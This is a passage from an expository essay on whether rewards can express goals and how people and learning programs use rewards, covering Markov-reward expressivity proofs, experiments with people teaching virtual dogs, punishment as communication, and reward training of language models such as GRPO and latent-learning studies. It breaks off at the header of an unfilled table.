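This debate builds on an older idea of Sutton's, the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Mathematicians and computer scientists have now worked out fairly precisely when this is true. The standard kind of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and the state that follows. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks.

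Their simplest examples include one that we can restate with buttons. A robot goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and presses one button per visit. We want it to press red in one room and green in the other, and we don't mind which is which. Let A_red, A_green, B_red and B_green be the rewards for pressing each button in rooms A and B. The two acceptable ways of acting earn A_red + B_green and A_green + B_red per round. The two unacceptable ways earn A_red + B_red and A_green + B_green. But

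(A_red + B_green) + (A_green + B_red) = (A_red + B_red) + (A_green + B_green)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. The acceptable ways can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards we choose. Discounting doesn't help, since it only multiplies each room's rewards by a fixed amount. The task becomes easy to express if the state includes the last button pressed, because we can then reward the robot for changing colour.

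Tasks that no reward can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments and found some that were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. They also found an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward if one exists and reports if none does. They showed too that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, which is awkward for designers.

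Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the other side and found the exact conditions under which a goal reduces to a Markov reward. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The preferences must meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

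- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for each step is then simply how much that step improves the history. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Write u(A) for the value of a history A, and tA for the same history with an extra step t at the beginning. The condition amounts to

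u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and γ(t) is 0.5, the gap of 6 must shrink to 3 once both histories begin with t. An earlier step may make later differences matter less, but it can't reverse them. The task with the buttons breaks this rule, because pressing red in the first room makes green better in the second, and pressing green makes red better.

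Some goals fail the other conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness rules out treating happiness and justice as incomparable. Independence rules out some ways of avoiding risk. Skalse and Abate proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that many multi-objective and risk-averse tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward. *Reward is enough* lists trade-offs and risk-averse aims among the things a reward can represent, which is true of only some of them.

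All these results are about whether a reward can express a goal. A reward of +1 for winning at chess perfectly expresses the goal of winning, but knowing this doesn't tell us how many games a beginner would need to learn to win, or whether it ever would. A goal that no reward can express would not refute *Reward is enough* either, because an agent could develop sight and memory while pursuing some other goal. Abel and colleagues say that they ignore the effect of reward on the learning process, and they distinguish its role in defining a task from its role in helping the agent learn.

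One of their experiments shows how much the choice of reward can affect learning. A model-free learner had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without falling into a fire, and it sometimes slipped sideways. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned fairly slowly and often settled on a slightly different route from the cautious ones the researchers wanted. With a reward calculated from those cautious routes, it learned one of them quickly. The researchers had expected this because the second reward already contained so much of their knowledge about how to cross the grid.

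## Experiments with people who teach by reward and punishment

Parents and dog owners, like the designers of the reward in Abel and colleagues' grid, try to pass on what they know through rewards. They use evaluative feedback, the rewards and punishments a teacher gives in response to a learner's actions. How much this can teach depends on how much information the feedback contains and how the learner interprets it.

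### How much a reward can tell a pupil

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The simplest version would learn from rewards and punishments. Turing had experimented with one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

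Turing concluded that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process". If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined how sore a child would be after discovering the text of the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no".

We can work out roughly how many answers the child would need. A yes/no signal carries at most one bit, enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Two signals can distinguish four possibilities, three can distinguish eight, and choosing one of N takes log₂ N bits. The poem's first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters, counting spaces. If the child knows no English, each could be any of 27 characters (the 26 letters and the space), so the line contains 33 × log₂ 27, or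 about 157, bits. The child would need at least 157 answers to learn that line. A child who speaks English would need far fewer, since most strings of 33 characters aren't English, but it would have to have learned English some other way.

The same arithmetic applies to a modern teaching experiment. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles, three by three, with a house in the top right corner. From each of the other eight tiles, a dog could step onto any neighbouring tile. That gives it two choices in each of three corners, three on each of the four edges and four in the centre. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the number of possible policies is

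2³ × 3⁴ × 4 = 2,592

Since log₂ 2,592 is about 11.3, a teacher who can only signal "right" or "wrong" needs at least 12 signals to be sure of picking out one policy. A dog that tries steps and rules out those marked wrong would need about 12 signals on average and 14 at worst, if the teacher made no mistakes. The task is tiny, but doubling the width and height of the grid would multiply the number of possible policies by many billions.

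One bit per signal is an upper limit. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that the useful information in a reward depends on how unpredictable the reward is. If a pupil already succeeds nine times in ten, each right-or-wrong signal carries only about 0.47 bits on average, and if the pupil always succeeds, the signals carry no information.

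In 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues, made a similar estimate for language models. Training on examples provides some information with every word or part of a word, while training by reward provides a fixed amount per attempt, however long the attempt is. If attempts run to thousands of words, training by reward supplies about a thousandth as much information per word. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the rewards contained about 320,000 bits in total, or 40 kilobytes.

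Turing's limit applies only to what a teacher conveys through rewards, not to what a pupil learns by looking around. Blodgett's rats, for example, learned a good deal about a maze without any teacher. To get around the limit, Turing proposed giving the machine what he called "unemotional" channels. The teacher would use rewards to train the machine to obey orders in some language, and could then give most of the lessons as orders, with far fewer rewards and punishments. For example, a dog that understood "up, up, right, right" could be directed to the house without biscuits.

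### Two ways to learn from a biscuit

Ho and colleagues describe two learners that respond to the same feedback differently. A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect. It values an action by the discounted total of the feedback it can expect:

value = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for the next action, f₁ the feedback for the one after, and so on, and γ is the discount rate. The learner can be model-free or model-based.

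An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about which action the teacher considers correct. It starts with some idea of which policies the teacher might have in mind and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(π\* | h) ∝ P(h | π\*) P(π\*)

Here π\* is the policy the teacher wants, and h is the history of the learner's actions and the feedback it got. P(π\*) is the probability the learner gave that policy before the lesson, and P(h | π\*) is the probability that the teacher would give this feedback if that were the policy they wanted. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner then takes the action most likely to be correct.

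In the version the researchers programmed, feedback runs from −1 for a shock to +1 for a biscuit, and feedback of size f multiplies the odds that an action is correct by e²ᶠ. If the teacher does nothing, the odds don't change. Suppose a dog is in the bottom left corner, where its program rates "up" and "right" as equally likely to be correct. It goes up and gets a biscuit. The odds on "up" rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. Mild praise, worth +0.5, would have raised the probability only to 73%. A second biscuit for the same step raises it from 88% to 98%.

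The two kinds of learner often behave alike. If the task is to press one lever, for example, both will press it when praised for doing so. A teacher's choice of feedback reveals which kind the teacher has in mind only when the task has several steps that the pupil can repeat.

### A dog that walks in circles

In the experiments, a dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the house is in the top right. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are flowerbeds. The dog's owner gives it a biscuit for each step along the path towards the house.

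If Fido is an action-signalling learner, he can learn most of what he needs to know from four biscuits. If he is a reward-maximising learner, going into the house is a mistake, because the biscuits stop there. He can earn more by repeatedly stepping forward for a biscuit and stepping back for nothing. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. The idea comes from work by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell in 1999 on how to reward a learning program for partial progress without changing what it ends up doing.

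The owner might start to punish every wrong step as heavily as she rewards every right one. This stops the stepping back and forth, but Fido can now walk in a loop, going up twice and right once along the path, down through two flowerbeds, and left to where he started. He gets four biscuits and two shocks on each loop, because stepping out of the flowerbeds also counts as correct. The table shows what each route is worth, counting a biscuit as +1 and a shock as −1.

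| What Fido does | Feedback | Value if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight home | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 3.44 | 1.88 |
| Steps forward and back for ever, unpunished | +1, 0, repeated | 5.26 | 1.33 |
| Circles through the flowerbeds for ever | +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, repeated | 4.09 | 1.62 |

With γ = 0.9, both ways of staying outside are worth more than going home. To avoid this, the owner could reward Fido only for entering the house, or reduce the biscuits along the way until the shocks outweighed them. Ho and colleagues prove that if a teacher's feedback never changes and contains a positive reward cycle, a learner that maximises reward will not settle on what the teacher wants.

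The researchers could use such cycles to test whether people think of rewards as incentives or as messages. People who think of rewards as incentives should avoid creating the cycles, or remove them once a pupil begins to exploit them, while people who think of rewards as messages have no reason to do either.

### Teaching virtual dogs and children

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 dogs take one step each. They knew that the dogs should learn to reach the house by the path. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that contained a positive reward cycle. On average, a dog would earn +1.20 by walking the six-step circle through the flowerbeds.

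Participants might have created cycles by accident if they thought a scolding hurt a dog more than a word of praise pleased it, so the researchers asked them what a dog would prefer. For example, 25 thought a dog would rather be scolded twice and praised twice than receive neither. The count of 36 includes a circle through the flowerbeds only if the participant's answers implied that a dog would want to walk it.

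Another possible problem was that the scale mixed shocks and biscuits, which are punishments and rewards in the laboratory sense, with scolding and praise, which are already a kind of speech. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half could give only physical feedback, such as a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit, and half could only praise or scold. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group. People seem to have used physical rewards and punishments much as they used praise and scolding.

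These participants saw each dog only once, whereas real teachers follow a pupil over time and might remove the cycles as it improves. In the next experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight "game days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did, though none of them seemed to suspect this. On the last day, the dog walked the six-step circle, and the participants gave it a total of +0.67 on average. When another 41 people taught a dog that had already behaved perfectly for seven days, the total for the circle was +0.19, not significantly different from zero. This group still rewarded each correct step along the path at a little under half the maximum.

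The falling totals are somewhat ambiguous. People may have been phasing out an incentive, as a dog trainer might. But if they meant praise as a message, they would also have had less need to repeat it to a dog that had got everything right for a week.

In the last set of experiments, the pupils actually learned from people's feedback. Each of the three studies had 180 people, who each taught one learner over ten game days of up to ten steps each. The learner used one of six algorithms, with 30 people teaching each kind. Four of the algorithms maximised reward. These were either model-free or model-based, and started out either neutral or optimistic about steps they hadn't tried. The other two were action-signalling learners with different starting assumptions about what a teacher might want. In the third study, the learner was presented as a muddy four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach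 the bathroom by the wooden floor without crossing a white carpet, and people could only praise or scold him.

People taught all six kinds of learner to stay mostly on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably entered the house. The reward-maximising learners tended to walk up and down the path collecting praise. Of these, the model-based learners were better at working out how to earn reward but learned the task less well overall than the model-free ones.

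The teachers could see this happening but did not cut the rewards that their pupils were exploiting. In the first of the three studies, they gave slightly larger rewards for the intermediate steps to the model-based learners than to the model-free ones. In the second, they were more generous to reward-maximising pupils for the later steps on the path. A teacher who uses praise to communicate might well do this, since a pupil that gets to the door and turns round seems to need the instruction repeated. But the larger rewards give a reward-maximising pupil more reason to keep repeating those steps instead of finishing.

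Engineers had found similar failures before. In 2001, Charles Isbell and colleagues let people train a program by reward and punishment, and the program had trouble learning what its trainers wanted. According to Ho and colleagues, even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake, and some programmers have since built machines that interpret feedback as a signal, and people found these machines easier to teach.

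### What the teachers may have had in mind

Reward cycles are a problem only if the learner looks far enough ahead. In the last column of the table, where γ is 0.5, Fido does best by going home. If γ is 0, he cares only about the next feedback and repeats, in each place, the step that earned the most there, so a biscuit for every correct step would teach him the whole route.

That short-sighted dog learns much as Thorndike's cats did, so a participant who believed in the law of effect could have given the same feedback as one who meant each biscuit as a message. Ho and colleagues found that people's feedback contained profitable cycles over a range of discount rates, so the result doesn't depend on one value of γ. But the range can't include a dog that ignores the future completely. The experiments are strong evidence that people don't design incentives for a far-sighted learner, but weaker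 evidence that people don't expect rewards to build habits.

Programmers have tried making machines short-sighted for this reason. This prevents the circling, but the machine then can't use what it learns about one step to plan others.

The participants also differed in what they rewarded and punished. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the action-signalling model predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, and punished any step into the flowerbeds. Most of these 16 had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task, so they had not misunderstood it. Perhaps they meant to teach "stay on the path" before teaching which way to go, or expected a dog to understand paths and gardens as kinds of place. An action-signalling learner would wrongly conclude from some of their rewards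 that steps away from the house were correct.

The researchers simulated teachers who used pure incentives, rewarding learners for entering the house by the path and punishing them for walking backwards or entering the garden, with no reward for the steps in between. All six learners eventually learned the task from these teachers, including the two that interpret feedback as a signal. Simulated teachers who marked each step right or wrong succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners. In this task, a teacher who doesn't know what kind of learner she has would therefore do better with pure incentives, though hardly anyone chose them.

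None of this shows how dogs or children learn. Ho and colleagues argue that dogs and children are good at maximising rewards, so people's methods should fail with them unless they also understand feedback as communication. Since people do train dogs and bring up children successfully, the researchers think dogs and children probably understand feedback this way. Independent evidence gives this some support, because dogs, unlike wolves, respond to signs that someone means to communicate, such as eye contact. But an owner in a real garden can also call the dog, point, or lead it to the door, which are the "unemotional" channels that Turing wanted. The dog may learn the route from them and need the biscuit only as a reason to come in. A real dog also gets full or tired, while praise never loses its effect on a program.

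Rewards and messages are hard to separate completely. Nobody teaches by using a shock to mean "correct", though it would work just as well as praise if the choice of signal were arbitrary. A biscuit probably works as a sign of approval partly because dogs like biscuits.

### Why a message might teach more than an incentive

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier theoretical paper, argued that a pupil gains by treating feedback as information. A toddler named Maria is trying to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then leaves the room. If Maria wanted only the smiles, she should now stop, just as an animal stops visiting a path that no longer has honey on it. But she keeps trying and opens the box. She seems to have taken the smile to mean she was on the right track.

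Their other example is a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student doesn't much like them at first, but he keeps writing them years after the mentor stops reading his work, because he has come to find them satisfying.

The general argument depends on the difference between reward and value. Eating honey is a reward, while unscrewing the jar has value only because of what it leads to. When Maria pulls at the lid of a box, her mother smiles. Her mother knows that pulling has value because it will eventually open the box, but Maria doesn't. Maria learns how to get smiles if she treats the smile as a reward, but if she treats it as information about value, she learns something about boxes, which is more useful and remains true after her mother has left.

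Both examples have other explanations. Maria may simply want what is in the box. The student's other readers may like clear sentences too, and years of practice could have made writing them a habit. Adams's rats kept pressing their lever out of habit, and nobody would say that they had internalised the value of pressing. Behaviour that outlasts its reward is therefore only weak evidence that the learner took the reward as a message. The evidence would be stronger if one smile were enough to produce the behaviour, or if the smile's effect depended on what Maria thought her mother knew.

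Some evidence suggests that people's responses to praise and criticism depend on what they believe about the teacher. Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others found that people who think a teacher doesn't know their ability take praise as good news and criticism as bad. If they think the teacher does know, this can reverse, because warm praise for an easy task then suggests that the teacher expects little of them, and criticism suggests that the teacher expects more. A learner that only added up rewards would respond to the praise the same way in both cases.

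### Punishment as a message

Punishment may not have to hurt if people interpret it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on this. People expected harmless punishments that conveyed a clear message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations they consistently preferred the harmless ones. They looked for the message in a punishment and expected a wrongdoer to learn more from it when its message was clear.

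These results mostly concern what people expect punishment to do. The expectation makes sense when the offender doesn't know that an act is wrong, because pointing it out may be enough, but less so when the offender knows and does it anyway.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, tested harmless punishment for much longer than most studies. They had 224 students play a game in groups of four for 40 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token in the fund returned 0.4 to each player. The group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned more by keeping their own tokens.

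In some groups, players could pay to reduce each other's earnings after each round, and contributions rose throughout the game. In others, players could give each other disapproval points that didn't affect anyone's earnings. Contributions there rose until the seventh round, then fell, and ended no higher than in groups without sanctions. Contributions in the groups without sanctions unexpectedly recovered for a while around the middle of the game, which slightly complicates the comparison, but the difference between the two kinds of punishment was large.

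The game gave the players almost nothing to learn, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that punishment works as communication. Before the game began, the experimenters told the players that the group would earn most if everyone contributed fully, and that anyone who gave less than the others would end up with more money than them. Disapproval could remind players of this but could hardly teach it. In terms of the learning–performance distinction, they already knew what the others wanted, and the fines gave them a continuing reason to do it. Sparks and colleagues suggest that people eventually learn to ignore disapproval that has no consequences, much as children learn which teachers never follow through on a threat.

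People may also punish for several reasons at once. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game about whether to cooperate, punished an uncooperative partner less if they could first tell that partner how they felt. Even then, they punished a good deal, so people seem to punish only partly to send a message.

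What people learn from a punishment also depends on who gives it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, asked 358 people to read about invented societies in which, for example, an authority caught someone "daxing" and could take away all, half or none of that person's "jats". The readers couldn't know in advance whether daxing was wrong. If the story said that the authority cared about justice, they concluded from a punishment that daxing was wrong, and a harsh punishment convinced them more than a mild one. Punishment changed the readers' minds much less if the authority didn't particularly care about justice.

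Readers also used the punishment to judge the authority. When they already believed an act was harmless, they took a punishment for it as a sign of bias. Radkani and colleagues explain both effects with a model in which observers revise their beliefs about the act and the authority together. The model resembles Ho's action-signalling learner, but that learner assumes the teacher is honest and infers only the task. When observers don't assume the authority is honest, the same punishment can teach one observer that an act is wrong and another that the authority is unfair.

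Radkani's participants read about someone else's punishment, and most work on what punishments mean has the same limitation. In *Undoing harm*, Mott and Solomon (2025) distinguished punishments aimed at hurting the offender from those aimed at the offence. In one of their studies, participants predicted that recipients who mistook one kind for the other would behave according to the punishment they thought they had received. This shows that ordinary people have a detailed theory of punishment as communication, but not that the theory is true of the people they punish.

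### Rewards that reduce interest

Research on the undermining effect gives better evidence about learners, because researchers measured what the learners did afterwards. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise after they drew, and gave the rest nothing. When the pens were available during classroom free play a week or two later, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about half as much of their time drawing as the others did.

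This is difficult to explain if reward only strengthens what it follows. The children in both rewarded groups drew and then received a certificate, so both groups should have drawn more afterwards. A far-sighted reward-maximiser would also draw more while certificates were on offer, then return to its earlier level when they stopped, but it would have no reason to fall below that level. The two rewarded groups differed in what the children could conclude about why they were drawing. A child who drew to get a certificate may decide that drawing is something people do for certificates.

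Edward Deci, who had found a similar effect with students paid to solve puzzles, explained it by distinguishing controlling rewards from informational ones. People lose interest in an activity when they experience a reward as an attempt to control them, and gain interest when they take it as a sign that they are doing well. Ho and colleagues suggest that this roughly matches their distinction between feedback as reinforcement and feedback as communication. If so, people's habit of using rewards to inform may protect a pupil's interest, even though it teaches a reward-maximising program to walk in circles.

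The match is loose because a promised certificate also communicates something, though not what the teacher intended. The undermining effect may therefore occur because pupils read a message into an incentive. Deci's distinction would also have the circularity that Chomsky found in Skinner if researchers decided that a reward was controlling only after seeing interest fall. They can avoid this by varying something definite beforehand, such as whether they promise the reward, as Lepper and colleagues did.

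Psychologists have argued about how common the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed the experiments and concluded that rewards did harm only under narrow conditions. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments and found that expected tangible rewards generally reduced how much people later chose to do the activity. Praise tended to increase it, though less clearly in children than in students. Both reviews mainly covered activities that people already found interesting. A reward can't reduce a child's interest in practising scales if the child has none, and it may get the child to start.

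## Training experiments with and without reward in artificial agents

In experiments with people and animals, researchers can rarely be sure that no hidden reward affected learning. They can rule this out more easily with a program, which receives only the rewards that its training code calculates. They can also make identical copies of a program, train them with different rewards or with none, and compare the results. Most recent experiments of this kind use language models, which companies train partly without reward and partly with it.

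### From predicting text to earning rewards

Companies first pretrain a model to predict text, with no reward. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, where it still learns by predicting each word. Reinforcement learning normally comes next, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this as the usual order in industry.

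In reward training, the language model is the agent. Each word or part of a word it writes is an action, and its state is all the text so far. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. The reward may come from a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to predict how people would score an output. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can instead check the final answer or run the code, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

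AlphaZero began by playing Go at random, but a language model starts its reward training with a great deal of knowledge. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues point out that developers also tend to penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which keeps its language fluent. This training therefore mostly shifts probability between answers the model could already give.

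### Scoring answers against their group

Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is one of the most common methods of reward training. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. The method then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of the group:

A = (r − m) / s

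Here r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and only one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If three of the four are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.58. A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a common one. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question.

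GRPO also limits each update through clipping. Once a word's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, the method stops increasing it.

### Training with the scores removed

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, adapted Tolman's design, in which food is introduced late, to language models. They used GRPO without a program to check the answers and set every advantage to 1, so training treated right and wrong answers alike.

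The researchers trained six models on mathematics problems, with four answers to each problem, and tested them on six sets of other problems. Some models were rewarded for correct answers throughout training, and others only after an unrewarded phase. The table gives the average percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt. The number before "B" in a model's name is how many billions of parameters it has, which are the values that training changes.

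| Model | Before training | No reward | Reward throughout | No reward, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models improved without reward, by between 30% and 73% as much as they improved with it.

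Xiong and colleagues also trained two models to operate phones and computers from screenshots. On one test, the smaller model chose the right type of action 38.3% of the time before training, 54.7% after rewarded training and 67.3% after unrewarded training. The larger model gained only 2 points on this test after unrewarded training. On another test, both kinds of training made it slightly or considerably worse.

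It is surprising that approving every answer helps, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and cannot all rise. Suppose a model answers "12" 60% of the time and "15" 40% of the time. Training pushes "12" up more often, but each push on "15" is stronger, because a push is larger when the probability has further to rise. On average the pushes cancel, since 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

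A consistent improvement must therefore come from some other feature of the method, possibly how it treats length. The formula that Xiong and colleagues used divides each answer's contribution by the number of words and word fragments in it. When every advantage is 1, this amounts to giving each answer a reward of 1 divided by its length. So the "unrewarded" models may have had a small hidden reward for brevity, much as the rats in empty mazes may have had one for getting out. Brevity could easily help a model that tends to keep writing until it reaches the length limit.

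### Learning or performance?

Llama-3.1-8B gained the most without reward, but its starting score is suspiciously low. It scored 23.0% on a set of grade-school word problems, half the score of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Meta, its developer, had reported a score of about 84% on the same problems when the model saw worked examples first, so it could evidently solve most of them already. When its score rose to 64.4% after unrewarded training, much of the change may have come from finishing its answers or putting them in a form that the marking program recognised. If so, the model's behaviour improved although it may have learned no mathematics. That would be almost the reverse of latent learning in Tolman's rats, which learned something that their behaviour did not yet show.

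The evidence that an unrewarded phase makes later rewards work better is weak. The gains over reward alone range from 0.4 to 3.1 points, and the scores are the best average that each model reached, which favours lucky results. On one of the six tests, which has only 30 problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved two more after the two-phase training than after reward alone, and without those two its average would have been lower. The two-phase models scored higher in all six comparisons, which is unlikely to be pure chance. But if each phase lasted 500 steps, as the published settings suggest, they also trained for twice as long.

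Xiong and colleagues support their reading with a theorem. It assumes that the better a word is, the more the model has come to favour it since training began. Under that assumption, another unrewarded update leaves the model at least as good as it was at the start. But this assumes what the experiment was meant to test, which is whether a model comes to favour better answers without reward. If a model had come to favour worse answers, the same update would make them more common. And at the first step, when the model has not yet changed, the theorem holds even if the update leaves it unchanged.

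A rat in a maze can see where each turn leads, but a model that answers a mathematics problem by itself has only the problem and its own answer, so it gets no new information about which answers are right. Strengthening whatever a learner happens to do is closer to Thorndike's law of exercise than to Tolman's idea of learning a maze's layout.

Trappe ran a test closer to Tolman's, in which small programs explored a grid for 80 episodes before a goal appeared. As soon as it appeared, a program that replayed its experience between episodes reached it in 39.4% of attempts, compared with 6.5% for a program without replay and 65.8% for a Dyna learner, which stored an exact record of what led to what. The programs did get a reward for curiosity and a small penalty for each step, but neither could have indicated where the goal would be. Artificial agents can therefore show latent learning if they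 are designed to store and reuse what they have seen.

### Facts that a model knows but cannot use

Language models have no separate record of this kind unless someone adds one. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems usually fail at latent learning, which they define as learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful in a different one later.

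In one test, researchers trained a language model from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 things. Each fact, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", implies a reversed version, "fep are meeker than dax". The researchers included 20,000 facts and 19,800 of their reversals in the training data, and held back the other 200 reversals. After training, the model could recall the 200 facts whose reversals were missing, and it could reverse a fact given in its prompt. But it scored close to zero when it had to produce the missing reversals from memory.

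They got the same result with 4,096 codebooks, each of which matched 40 symbols to others. The training data included the complete list for every codebook, along with messages in code, but the messages for some codebooks never used certain symbols. The model could recite those lists in full, and it could encode the missing symbols when given the list, but it almost always failed to encode them from memory.

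The researchers based a further test on Tolman's mazes. A program moved through mazes of 25 or 49 rooms and could see only the five-by-five square of tiles around it. Each maze contained 20 objects. In training, the program had to go to 15 of them and often passed the other five. One version learned from reward in 3,072 mazes, while another learned to copy the shortest routes in 100 mazes. Both were much worse at finding the five objects they had only passed than the 15 they had been trained to reach, though they found some of the five by wandering. Their training also required them to reproduce what they saw, so they had not simply ignored those objects.

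Performance improved when the researchers gave the model between three and seven earlier episodes with each task, at least one of them relevant. The model then did very well on the missing reversals and codes. In the mazes it improved significantly but still did much worse than on the objects it had trained to find. The information had already been available, but ordinary training had stored it in a form that the model could use only for the task it was practising.

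Retrieval worked well only if the model had practised using such information. In the original reversal training, one document in eight stated a fact and its reversal together. Without those documents, the model scored about 12% on the missing reversals even with retrieval, and a similar change to the codebook training reduced its codebook score to about 6%. The researchers also selected the relevant episodes for the model, but an agent in use would have to find them itself.

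Lampinen and colleagues compare retrieval to the work of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores memories of particular events. In 1968 D. P. Kimble and E. G. Greene found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage, but Kimble and others found some in 1982, so rats may have more than one way of learning latently.

The model still did fairly well without retrieval when the missing facts were easy to guess from similar ones, as when most birds in the data had wings. Other researchers have found that models can combine facts from separate documents, though usually not often.

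### Two definitions of latent learning

Xiong's and Lampinen's teams reach opposite conclusions largely because they define latent learning differently. Xiong and colleagues count any improvement without reward, even at the task the model is practising, so they would class pretraining as latent learning on an enormous scale. Lampinen and colleagues define it as learning that can later be used for a new purpose, and treat reward as secondary. Their language models received no reward at any stage and still failed to use what they had learned in this way.

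Tolman's rats met both conditions, since they learned without food and later used what they had learned for a new purpose. Xiong and colleagues test only the absence of reward, while Lampinen and colleagues mainly test the change of purpose. A program that passes objects on its way to something else is like the thirsty rats that passed food on their way to water. Rats failed most often in experiments of that design, so the gap between animals and machines may be smaller than it looks.

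The results from Lampinen and colleagues suggest that removing the reward does not by itself give an agent flexible knowledge. A model that learns only by prediction can be just as narrow as one that learns from reward if its training never requires it to use a fact in more than one way.

### More reliable answers or new abilities

If a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, reward might add new abilities or just make existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The proportion of problems solved in k attempts is called pass@k. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem at each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

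1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt will usually fail on the first, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and testing it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Old problems, 1 attempt | Old problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
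|---|---|---|---|---|
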